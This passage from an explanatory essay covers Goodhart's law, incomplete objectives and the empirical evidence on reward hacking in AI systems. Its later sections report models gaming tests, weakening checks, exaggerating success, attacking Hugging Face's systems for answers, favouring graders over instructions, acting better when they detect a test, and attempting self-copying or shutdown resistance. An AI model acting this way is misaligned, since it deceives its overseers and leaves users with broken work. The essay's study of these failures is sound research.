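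A reporter who covers a council meeting has to stick to what happened, while someone inventing a scandal can make it as exciting as they like. The invented story may therefore get a high engagement score because it is untrue, regardless of its worth.

Majka and El-Mhamdi work out two cases of dependence. In the first, *G* and *E* are both normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, which is positive if better posts tend to get more flattering errors and negative if worse ones do. For a high threshold *m*, the average worth of the posts that pass is approximately

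(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

With equal variances and no covariance, the fraction is one half, as in the earlier example. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, it is 0.8 with no covariance, about 0.71 when *c* is 1, and 1 when *c* is −1. Negative covariance raises the fraction here because a good post must have reached the threshold despite an unfavourable error. Covariance changes how much of the score reflects the goal, but *G* keeps rising with *M* as long as the goal varies more than the error.

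The second case is much worse. *G* cannot fall below 0, the errors have a heavy tail, and the posts with the lowest *G* are the most prone to huge errors. As the threshold *m* rises, the average *G* of the posts that pass shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where *b* is now the exponent of the error's power law. If *b* is 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average *G* to a quarter. Selection therefore drives *G* towards 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only for this outcome, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used it more broadly. In this example a thinner tail makes *G* fall faster, so the damage can't be predicted from the tail's thickness alone.

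El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built an example in which the goal falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same small variance for every value of *G*. Both papers use distributions chosen to show what is possible, and neither measures the errors of a real feed. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

Such studies will be difficult, because a platform that could observe *G* at the extremes would not need a proxy. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers of general-purpose AI cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that the strong law is plausibly the default when optimisation is strong. The first claim is convincing, because a proxy's record in ordinary cases is little guide to extreme ones. The second is less secure, because the theorems show what follows from various kinds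 of error, but not which kind AI systems have.

Two other papers support the pattern of early gains followed by losses. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a "Goldilocks' Law" for proxies that carry limited information about the true goal. A sufficiently constrained agent can use such a proxy to improve on the status quo, but a sufficiently capable one causes a catastrophe. In experiments reported in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), the true score of answers chosen by a learned checker peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 0.10 at 2,048.

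### Brains, firms and peacocks

Proxies also fail where nobody has written down a formula. John and colleagues describe these cases in terms of a regulator, which has a goal, and agents, which the regulator rewards or selects according to a proxy. In their usage, a regulator can be a market or part of a brain, and an agent can be a habit. They expect pressure towards failure whenever rewards or selection depend on the proxy and agents can raise it without serving the goal. In 1902, for example, French officials in Hanoi offered a cent for every rat's tail. People soon noticed tailless rats running around the city, and some residents began to breed rats.

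John and colleagues treat the brain chemical dopamine as a proxy for how valuable an action is. Addictive drugs interfere with this signal directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug, and other activities come to seem less worthwhile. The researchers also mention the firm Lincoln Electric, which paid typists by the keystroke and apparently found some of them tapping the same key through their lunch hour.

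Measures can also stop tracking their goals in nature. Many female birds prefer redder males, perhaps because red pigment is a sign of good health, but some males have feathers whose structure makes them look redder without extra pigment. Opossums can have more young than they have teats, and one observer counted 18 newborns competing for 13 teats. The race to reach a teat seems to select for healthy infants, but it also rewards strong forearms, and marsupial infants have exceptionally strong ones.

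Their list also includes social media, where the company is the regulator and the videos and other content are the agents. On this account, the proxy can fail without anyone trying to cheat, because the feed favours whatever content happens to attract clicks. Robertson, del Rosario and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media may reduce online proxy failure*, apply the idea to threatening content, which holds people's attention even though they often say they would rather not see it.

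Competition makes such failures hard to avoid. In *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, Oliver Braganza argues that any proxy in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. The proxy also has to leave out long-term results, because decisions cannot wait for them. Journal editors would like to know whether other researchers can replicate a study, but they have to decide whether to publish it before anyone has tried.

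Whether something counts as a failure depends on whose goal we consider. Sweetness evolved as a sign of energy in food, and the artificial sweetener aspartame makes that sign unreliable, which is what dieters want. John and colleagues do not yet offer a general mathematical model of such failures, and they say their central hypothesis, that more complex systems make failure more likely, has not been rigorously tested.

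John and colleagues also explain why failure is often only partial. Some proxies have a causal link to the goal that is hard to fake. Others inflate but stay useful, as when all the competitors raise their scores and the best still score highest. Regulators also often face consequences for relying on a bad proxy. A company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, and a peahen that chooses a mate with too cumbersome a tail may have sons that do not survive. John and colleagues expect the worst and most persistent failures where such consequences are weak. For example, a platform that loses money when it drives users away may lose none when it harms people who never use it.

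## What happens to the values that an objective leaves out?

Even a perfectly accurate proxy can do damage if it leaves out things people value. Suppose a platform measures its advertising revenue to the penny, so there are no measurement errors to exploit, and arranges its feed to raise that revenue. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so whatever goes towards revenue cannot go towards anything else people value.

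### A world with a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this problem. It represents a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each of the *L* attributes that people care about. The state's true value, *U*, and a cost function, *C*, both rise when any attribute rises. Only states where *C* is within a fixed budget are possible, and each attribute has a lower bound.

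The designer gives a machine an objective whose score rises with each of some attributes and does not depend on the rest. The machine then changes the world, within the budget, until the score is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make no assumption about how the machine does this.

Their Theorem 1 is that if the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound. Suppose a feed that scores only revenue has settled with some diversity of content left. The machine could give up a little of that diversity without affecting the score, then spend the freed budget on more revenue. That would raise the score, so the feed cannot have settled on the highest-scoring state. The same reasoning applies however little diversity remains and however much people care about it, because *U* appears nowhere in the proof.

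The proof assumes that the score keeps rising with each attribute the objective mentions, so it doesn't cover an objective such as making exactly one million paperclips. It also assumes that every attribute competes for the same budget. If diverse content kept people subscribed, a machine maximising revenue would have a reason to keep some of it, but the model doesn't include such links between attributes. Stuart Russell puts the point more cautiously, saying that a system in this position "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

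### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, interaction quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four quantities. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to raise only revenue and interaction quality.

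The feed begins with a chronological or random ranking, which has plenty of diversity and well-being. Suppose the two attributes in the objective start at 3, the two it leaves out (diversity and well-being) start at 6, and none can fall below zero. Suppose also that the first two rise together while the other two fall together.

| Revenue and interaction quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Score | Total value |
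| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system uses spare budget, and nobody loses anything. It then starts to trade diversity and well-being for what its score measures. The early trades are good ones, because the feed had more of both than the best mixture requires. At (5, 5, 5, 5), gaining one unit of revenue means losing one unit of diversity. By (7, 7, 1, 1), it means losing about seven, and the system continues because its score does not include diversity.

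Total value falls below its starting level only when the score has reached about 94% of its maximum. Most of the damage comes from the last few per cent, so a system that stopped a little early would have done some good. Whether users end up worse off also depends on where the feed starts. A feed that began at (2, 2, 2, 2), worth 8, would also end at 14.1, and its users would be much better off.

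An objective that mentions more of the four attributes leads to a higher total. With one attribute the total is 10, and with three it is 17.3. Choosing a different pair would not help, because the attributes are interchangeable in this example.

### Can the harm be unlimited?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows that, under a certain condition, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push true value down to or below any given level, however terrible, provided that an attribute the objective leaves out has a low enough lower bound.

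The condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or below that level. Diminishing returns, together with some technical assumptions, guarantee this.

The four-attribute feed cannot show unlimited harm, although the paper presents it as meeting the theorem's conditions. Squaring makes a negative amount of diversity as costly as a positive amount, so the system gains nothing by going below zero, and the damage stops at 14.1. A simpler example from the philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works better. There are two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, and true value is *x* + *y*. The budget is

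2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

and the objective mentions only happiness. With lower bounds of zero, the machine ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and the total drops to −5.7. If it can fall to −100, the total is −95.7. In that last step, the machine gives up 90 units of beauty for less than a ten-thousandth of a unit of happiness.

One of Neth's two objections to the theorem is that it shows only what would happen if lower bounds were very low, and they may not be. If the two-attribute world starts at (2, 2), worth 4, and neither attribute can go below zero, optimising happiness leaves people slightly better off, at 4.25.

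The other objection is that the theorem excludes any view on which things can only get so bad. Suppose the worst possible world has a value of 0. Then every feasible state is worth at least 0, including states with ever more negative amounts of beauty, so the set of states worth at least 0 is unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth rescales the value of each state to lie between 0 and 1 while keeping the states in the same order, and the machine still heads for the same bad outcome. The compactness condition therefore cannot explain the harm, because a change of scale can make the condition fail without changing what the machine does.

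Both objections seem right. They don't affect Theorem 1, but it shows only that the unmentioned attributes end up at their minimum, so we still have to show that this is bad.

### Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to fill the gap. **Minimal Balance** requires at least one unmentioned attribute to be above its minimum in every possible state where true value is highest. Optimising the proxy drives all the unmentioned attributes to their minimum, so it cannot lead to a best state. The feed example meets this condition, since its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5).

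An outcome can fall short of the best possible world without being a disaster, so the **Actual Balance** condition compares the outcome with the present. It requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. If the condition holds, optimising the proxy for long enough must leave people worse off than doing nothing. The feed that starts at (3, 3, 6, 6) meets the condition. Its starting value is 18, while the best feed with no diversity is worth 17.3.

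Neth illustrates this with a university department that counts publications. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers to publish many more. But if the papers' significance fell to its minimum, no number of them would make the department's research better than it is now.

Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary for harm. A feed that starts at (4, 4, 4, 4) fails the condition because its value, 16, is below 17.3. Optimising revenue and interaction quality would still reduce that value to 14.1, because the system sacrifices both unmentioned attributes rather than just one.

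Neth calculates that, in the feed example, the designer loses 5.9 compared with the best possible feed and 3.9 compared with the starting one. Finding out what users really value and optimising for that would be worthwhile if the effort involved a loss of less than 5.9.

These conditions are an improvement because people can argue about them sensibly. They have to decide whether the objective omits something so important that nothing could make up for losing it completely, not whether the world could become infinitely bad. The answer may differ from feed to feed. Neth needs only a ranking of states for Actual Balance, whereas compactness depends on how far apart the states' values are.

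The results show only where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there. Neth considers this the model's most important limitation. A platform might change its objective, or go out of business, long before diversity reached zero.

### An objective that mentions everything

An objective that includes every attribute can still give them the wrong weights. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call such objectives tradeoff proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They looked at states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. Even when people would hate such a state, some objective that rewards every attribute has its highest score there.

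In the feed example, suppose the score counts all four attributes but gives revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others. The system ends with revenue close to 10 and each of the other attributes at about 0.1. The total of 10.3 is worse than the 14.1 that came from leaving two attributes out.

Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a restaurant. It has accurate figures for meals served and customer satisfaction, and its objective favours more of both. It may still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to very dissatisfied customers. Including an attribute in the objective guarantees only that the system will not sacrifice it without gaining more of something else the objective favours.

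### One wrong state

Cross and colleagues also consider an objective that is almost entirely correct. In their example, researchers train an agent until its values differ from people's in at most a small share of possible states, and then let it optimise. This guarantee is far stronger than any that real training procedures offer.

In one example, two trains approach a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight on. Turning one train causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash. The agent agrees with people about three of the four outcomes.

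| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One of the optimisers they describe picks each outcome *x* with probability proportional to

e^(k × g(x))

where *g(x)* is the agent's value for the outcome and *k* is the strength of optimisation. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the trains crash 25% of the time when *k* is 0. At a strength of 10 they crash about 70% of the time, and at 50 more than 99%. If the agent had the right value for the crash, a strength of 10 would make a crash about a one-in-9,000 event and send both trains straight on 88% of the time. The same increase in ability therefore makes the junction much safer or much more dangerous, depending on one number.

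The general proof works the same way. It starts with people's own values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes only the value of the worst state, to 1. If people rate no state as perfect, the agent now prefers the worst state to all others. The researchers can exclude every such objective only if they tolerate no errors. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so an agent could misjudge just one of them, an error rate below one in a million, and still cause the worst outcome. If people consider some states perfect, the agent must misjudge all of those as well to cause that outcome, which leaves more room for harmless mistakes. Cross and colleagues show that when the world varies continuously, as positions and temperatures do, a catastrophic objective can pass any version of the test that allows some error, however small.

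These proofs show that such objectives exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues stress this. They describe their construction for the continuous case, which adds a thin spike of value at the worst possible state, as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to suit people well. An agent that understands railways well enough to get everything else right, yet values a crash above all, would need some explanation. Estimating the risk requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible objective, which the model does not include.

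But an error's rarity is less reassuring here than it would be for ordinary mistakes. A signal operator who is wrong about one setting in a million will probably never use it, but a powerful optimiser will search for the one it overvalues.

### Are nearly all objectives dangerous?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. A catastrophe is a result worse than a set threshold, which is no higher than what an agent with no knowledge of the world could achieve. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies there is useless but fairly safe.

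The argument is about how much information a designer would have to supply. Suppose the designer gives the agent a list of safe outcomes. Most of them will turn out to be impossible in the world as it is, so the list must be long enough to include one that the agent can bring about. If each has a probability *p* of being attainable, the list needs roughly 1/*p* entries. The theorem turns this into a minimum number of bits:

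bits ≥ (1/p) × D

In the paper's simplest case, *D* depends on the share of outcomes that are safe and on how reliably the designer wants the agent to reach a safe one.

This minimum can be enormous, but it can also be small. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome is attainable with a probability of one in a million, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. Then *D* is about 4 bits and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is smaller than many photo files. The numbers envisaged in the paper are far larger, perhaps terabytes to specify one outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to specify. Its conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare, which the theorem does not establish.

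The case for "virtually any" objective is weakest where the theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Anyone who knows that people dislike one blackout can guess that they would dislike the next. The paper replaces single outcomes with groups of similar ones and argues that this may not reduce the amount of information much, but it still treats the groups as unrelated.

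One of its examples is convincing without the theorem. An agent maintains the software for an electricity grid, and its objective is based on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages fall, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises because the agent has reduced a safety margin that its objective left out.

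### The paperclip maximiser as the limiting case

The paperclip maximiser is an extreme case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The objective includes only one attribute, the budget is all the matter and energy within reach, and nothing interrupts the optimisation. By Theorem 1, everything else that people value ends at its minimum, which for the number of people is zero. Actual Balance is easy to accept in this case, since almost everyone would agree that no quantity of paperclips could make up for human extinction.

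In the model, even a sensible goal can cause this harm. A machine that pursued nine of the ten things people care about would disregard the tenth just as the paperclip machine disregards people. But this result depends on the machine being able to control the whole budget, which is the most doubtful premise of the original argument.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) call the general claim Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Its weak version is the hypothesis that almost any goal people might specify would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. The related post *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the weak version from a stronger claim, that there is a single level of optimisation power beyond which almost any goal is deadly. Under the weak version, the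 dangerous level can differ between goals, and for some goals it could be higher than any machine will ever reach.

Kovarik and colleagues think the hypothesis may be impossible to test properly. An experiment would require building very powerful AI, which is unwise if the hypothesis might be true. The alternative is a theoretical model, but one that could assess the usual argument for extinction would need several awkward features:

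- Things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, cannot be basic ingredients of the model, because much of the real difficulty lies in defining them.
- The machine must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The machine must have realistic ways around restrictions. If people drew a chalk circle around a robot and told it to stay inside, it might persuade someone to act for it, build a helper, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had foreseen.

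The models above lack most of these features. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, everything people value is already a number on a list. A designer who had that list could tell the machine to raise whichever attribute was lowest, and the feed would stop at (5, 5, 5, 5). The railway junction has only four states, the worst of which is a train crash.

Each feature makes a model harder to analyse, and a model with all of them might be too complicated to prove much about. The lack of a rigorous proof that extreme optimisation would be fatal is therefore only weak evidence that it would be safe, and no evidence that it would be fatal. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that researchers might still make progress by splitting the question into smaller ones and studying each with a simpler model.

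## Do trained AI systems pursue the measure instead of the goal?

Researchers have trained many AI systems on imperfect measures to see what the systems learn. Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it. The reward is a proxy for what the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

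Trained AI systems often pursue the measure instead of the goal, and some recent cases are serious. But exploiting a measure in one task is different from having a lasting goal like the paperclip maximiser's, and there is much weaker evidence that trained systems have such goals.

### Boats, cars and hospital scans

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the program scored on average 20% more than human players.

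Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied such failures more systematically. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on these rewards, keeping a true reward for each task out of the training. The largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many adjustable parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as agent size increased, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

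In one traffic task, the true goal included short journeys, but the proxy was the cars' average speed. Small agents let a car join the highway, which slowed the others slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the slip road and kept it there. Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. The average speed is 50 mph if the car joins and everyone drives at 50, but 57 mph if it stays stopped and the others drive at 60, even though the waiting car never finishes its journey.

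The effect seemed to depend on the kind of flaw. Four of the rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to worse results as the agents grew. That is milder than the worst cases Cross and colleagues constructed in theory. Four others measured different things, such as speed instead of journey time, and three of those led to worse results. In the exception, the proxy rewarded an Atari pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better and survived longer, which also earned them more points in the game. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the sudden drops are worrying because steady improvement beforehand would give no warning of them.

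A system can also learn a shortcut when the measure has no mistake in it. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported that software trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays relied partly on recognising which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

### How far can a learned reward be trusted?

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models ask people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer, and train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement.

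Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far answers can be optimised against such a proxy before they get worse. Paying people to grade enough answers would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters graded answers in their place. The researchers used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

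They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved from the original language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-*n* this is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

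They called its square root *d*. Keeping the only answer gives a *d* of 0, choosing among 1,000 gives about 2.4, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 3.2. If the original model's average gold score is 0, the average after optimisation, *R*, approximately follows these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β ln d)

α reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation works against it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at 0 when *d* is twice as large. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes after choosing among about 1,400 answers, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. Too much best-of-*n* therefore usually loses some of the benefit without leaving the user worse off than before. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the original model because each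 step builds on the last, but it also has to move further to get the same improvement.

The proxy's score kept rising after the gold score had started to fall, so anyone watching only the proxy would have thought training was still going well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data each delayed or reduced the damage. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than guessing.

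Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons used for training, the proxy would keep rewarding length even after answers had become far too long. Independent, bell-curve errors cannot explain the fall, because they would only have slowed the improvement.

These results cover the gap between two reward models, but not the further gap between the answer a person prefers in a quick comparison and the one that would serve them best. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained language models on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

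*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) retells OpenAI's account of why several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. OpenAI had created a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and this reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The language models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train newer models, which learned to do the same.

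### Cheating on coding tasks

Language models now often work as agents that carry out long tasks by writing and running code. Developers usually check this work with automated tests, which an agent may be able to pass without doing what the user wanted. Rogero collects many cases in an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The institute opposes the race to build superintelligence, but most of the measurements come from AI companies and outside evaluators.

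One of those evaluators, METR (2026), tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours when it left them out. METR did not consider any of these figures reliable. Cheating had made the evaluators' own proxy for ability unreliable, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release.

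In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Rogero also describes how the coding company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software problems. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. A programmer might be praised for saving time this way at work, but it counts as cheating here because the test is meant to measure whether the model can solve the problem itself.

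Other cases are harder to excuse. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers. Models also cheat in ordinary use. The research group Transluce examined records of real coding sessions and often found agents exaggerating their success or weakening the checks on their work. It classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases.

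Asking a model not to cheat has had mixed results. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts under the original instructions. The rate was still 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and it rose to 95% when METR asked the model to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. Some newer models respond better. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates on tasks that had no legitimate solution:

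| Model and task | Ordinary instructions | Told not to hack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, using a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Impossible tasks make cheating easy to identify, because any apparent success must be false. They probably also make cheating more common than in everyday work, so these percentages do not show how often users encounter it.

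### Do better models cheat less?

The security company Gray Swan published a comparison of current models in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest hacking rate, at 0.8%, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

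Gray Swan ran each variant five times. If there was one variant per scenario, each model had 125 runs, and 0.8% is a single run. Small differences among the leaders mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck. It suggests that making models more capable does not inevitably make them cheat often. OpenAI also found evidence of improvement in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, where its monitors flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misbehaviour of all kinds about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

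A model may behave better when it recognises a test, which complicates these comparisons. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a scenario with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line to say that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut this to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was one scenario, and peralice, who had spent only a couple of days on the work, called it very tentative. On peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, though Gray Swan had scored the two models equally.

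METR had raised a similar worry in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, but it makes a low rate of cheating hard to interpret, because we would expect one both from an honest model and from a model that can tell when people are watching. It is also hard to build tests that give the model no reason to suspect it is being tested.

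The evidence is also mixed on whether larger or more capable models exploit flawed rewards more. Pan and colleagues found that larger agents did, but Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Rogero reports that more capable recent models generally cheated more on two benchmarks, Cursor's and ImpossibleBench, but OpenAI's GPT models were the exception on the first and Anthropic's Claude models on the second.

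*SpecBench* (Bingchen Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data-reading tool to an entire operating-system kernel. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but smaller models did worse on the hidden ones. The researchers treat the gap between visible and hidden scores as a measure of reward hacking. Some of it may reflect lack of skill, since a weak programmer who isn't gaming the tests can still write parts that work separately and fail when combined.

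These findings may be compatible. A more capable agent is better at finding ways to cheat, but it has less need to cheat on tasks it can do properly. If so, agents should cheat less on any particular set of tasks as they improve, but still cheat, perhaps in more sophisticated ways, on tasks that remain too hard for them. Rogero cites supporting evidence from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, in which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes started cheating on harder versions.

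### Does cheating turn into something worse?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might learn only a narrow trick, or it might learn to disregard what people want more generally. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They made a model aware of ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that they knew it could exploit. The model learned to cheat, and it also became much more likely to misbehave in ways the researchers had not rewarded, including deception and sabotage of safety research.

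Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in casual conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained in more complex tasks. The misbehaviour also spread much less when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, though nobody fully understands why. That result counts against the idea that high scores on a flawed test are enough to corrupt a model. What the model learns about the meaning of its behaviour seems to matter too.

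The experiment shows that cheating can spread, but the researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and given the model a head start. InternetUA reports that a later Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. Results from other models vary. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Its researchers found it harder than expected to teach models reward hacking by reinforcement. When they trained models on examples instead, the cheating spread to new coding problems much more readily in the GPT-OSS family than in the Qwen 3 family.

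Another experiment comes closer to testing whether training can make the measure itself the aim. In a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, Axel Højmark and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model different beliefs about what its users and developers wanted and what the grading system would reward. This let them see which it followed when human instructions and the grader conflicted. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

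This is some of the best evidence that a system can come to pursue the score instead of the task. Such a system still looks unlike a paperclip maximiser, because a model that aims to score well with whatever grader it expects will behave differently in different settings, and may do exactly what people want when the grading is good. According to the digest *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview described rationalised rule-breaking and made-up data but found no sign of unexpected coherent goals.

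### Looking for instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, describes a test closer to the thought experiment. They examined whether language models pursue the instrumental goals that Bostrom predicted, such as survival, when their instructions mention only some other aim. They wrote 76 tasks in which a model might, for example, copy itself, resist shutdown or hide unwanted behaviour. A second language model judged whether each response showed such a tendency.

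The researchers compared models trained directly with reinforcement learning to succeed at tasks, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human preferences. They expected the first group to show more instrumental behaviour, and it did. In one early trial, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

The result fits the theory, but the design cannot show that reinforcement learning was the cause. The models came from different companies and also differed in size, data and safety training. Those trained on human preferences had usually been through reinforcement learning too, with a reward model supplying the reward. A fairer test would train copies of one model with different amounts of reinforcement learning and keep everything else the same.

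The responses are also hard to interpret. Language models are trained on many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, so a short prompt about an AI facing shutdown may lead a model to continue the story. Copying itself can also help a model complete its assigned task, in which case the copying is weak evidence of what the model would do once that task was over. Stronger evidence would be a model that kept seeking resources or avoiding shutdown across many unrelated tasks, even when this made it perform worse on them. He et al. did not test for that. The cheating described above is not an example of it either, because an agent that steals the answers to a test is usually taking an instrumental step towards finishing that one test.

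### When the reward is people's approval

The experiments most relevant to social media use people's reactions as the reward. A language model trained this way may learn to be sycophantic, flattering people or agreeing with them when it should not.

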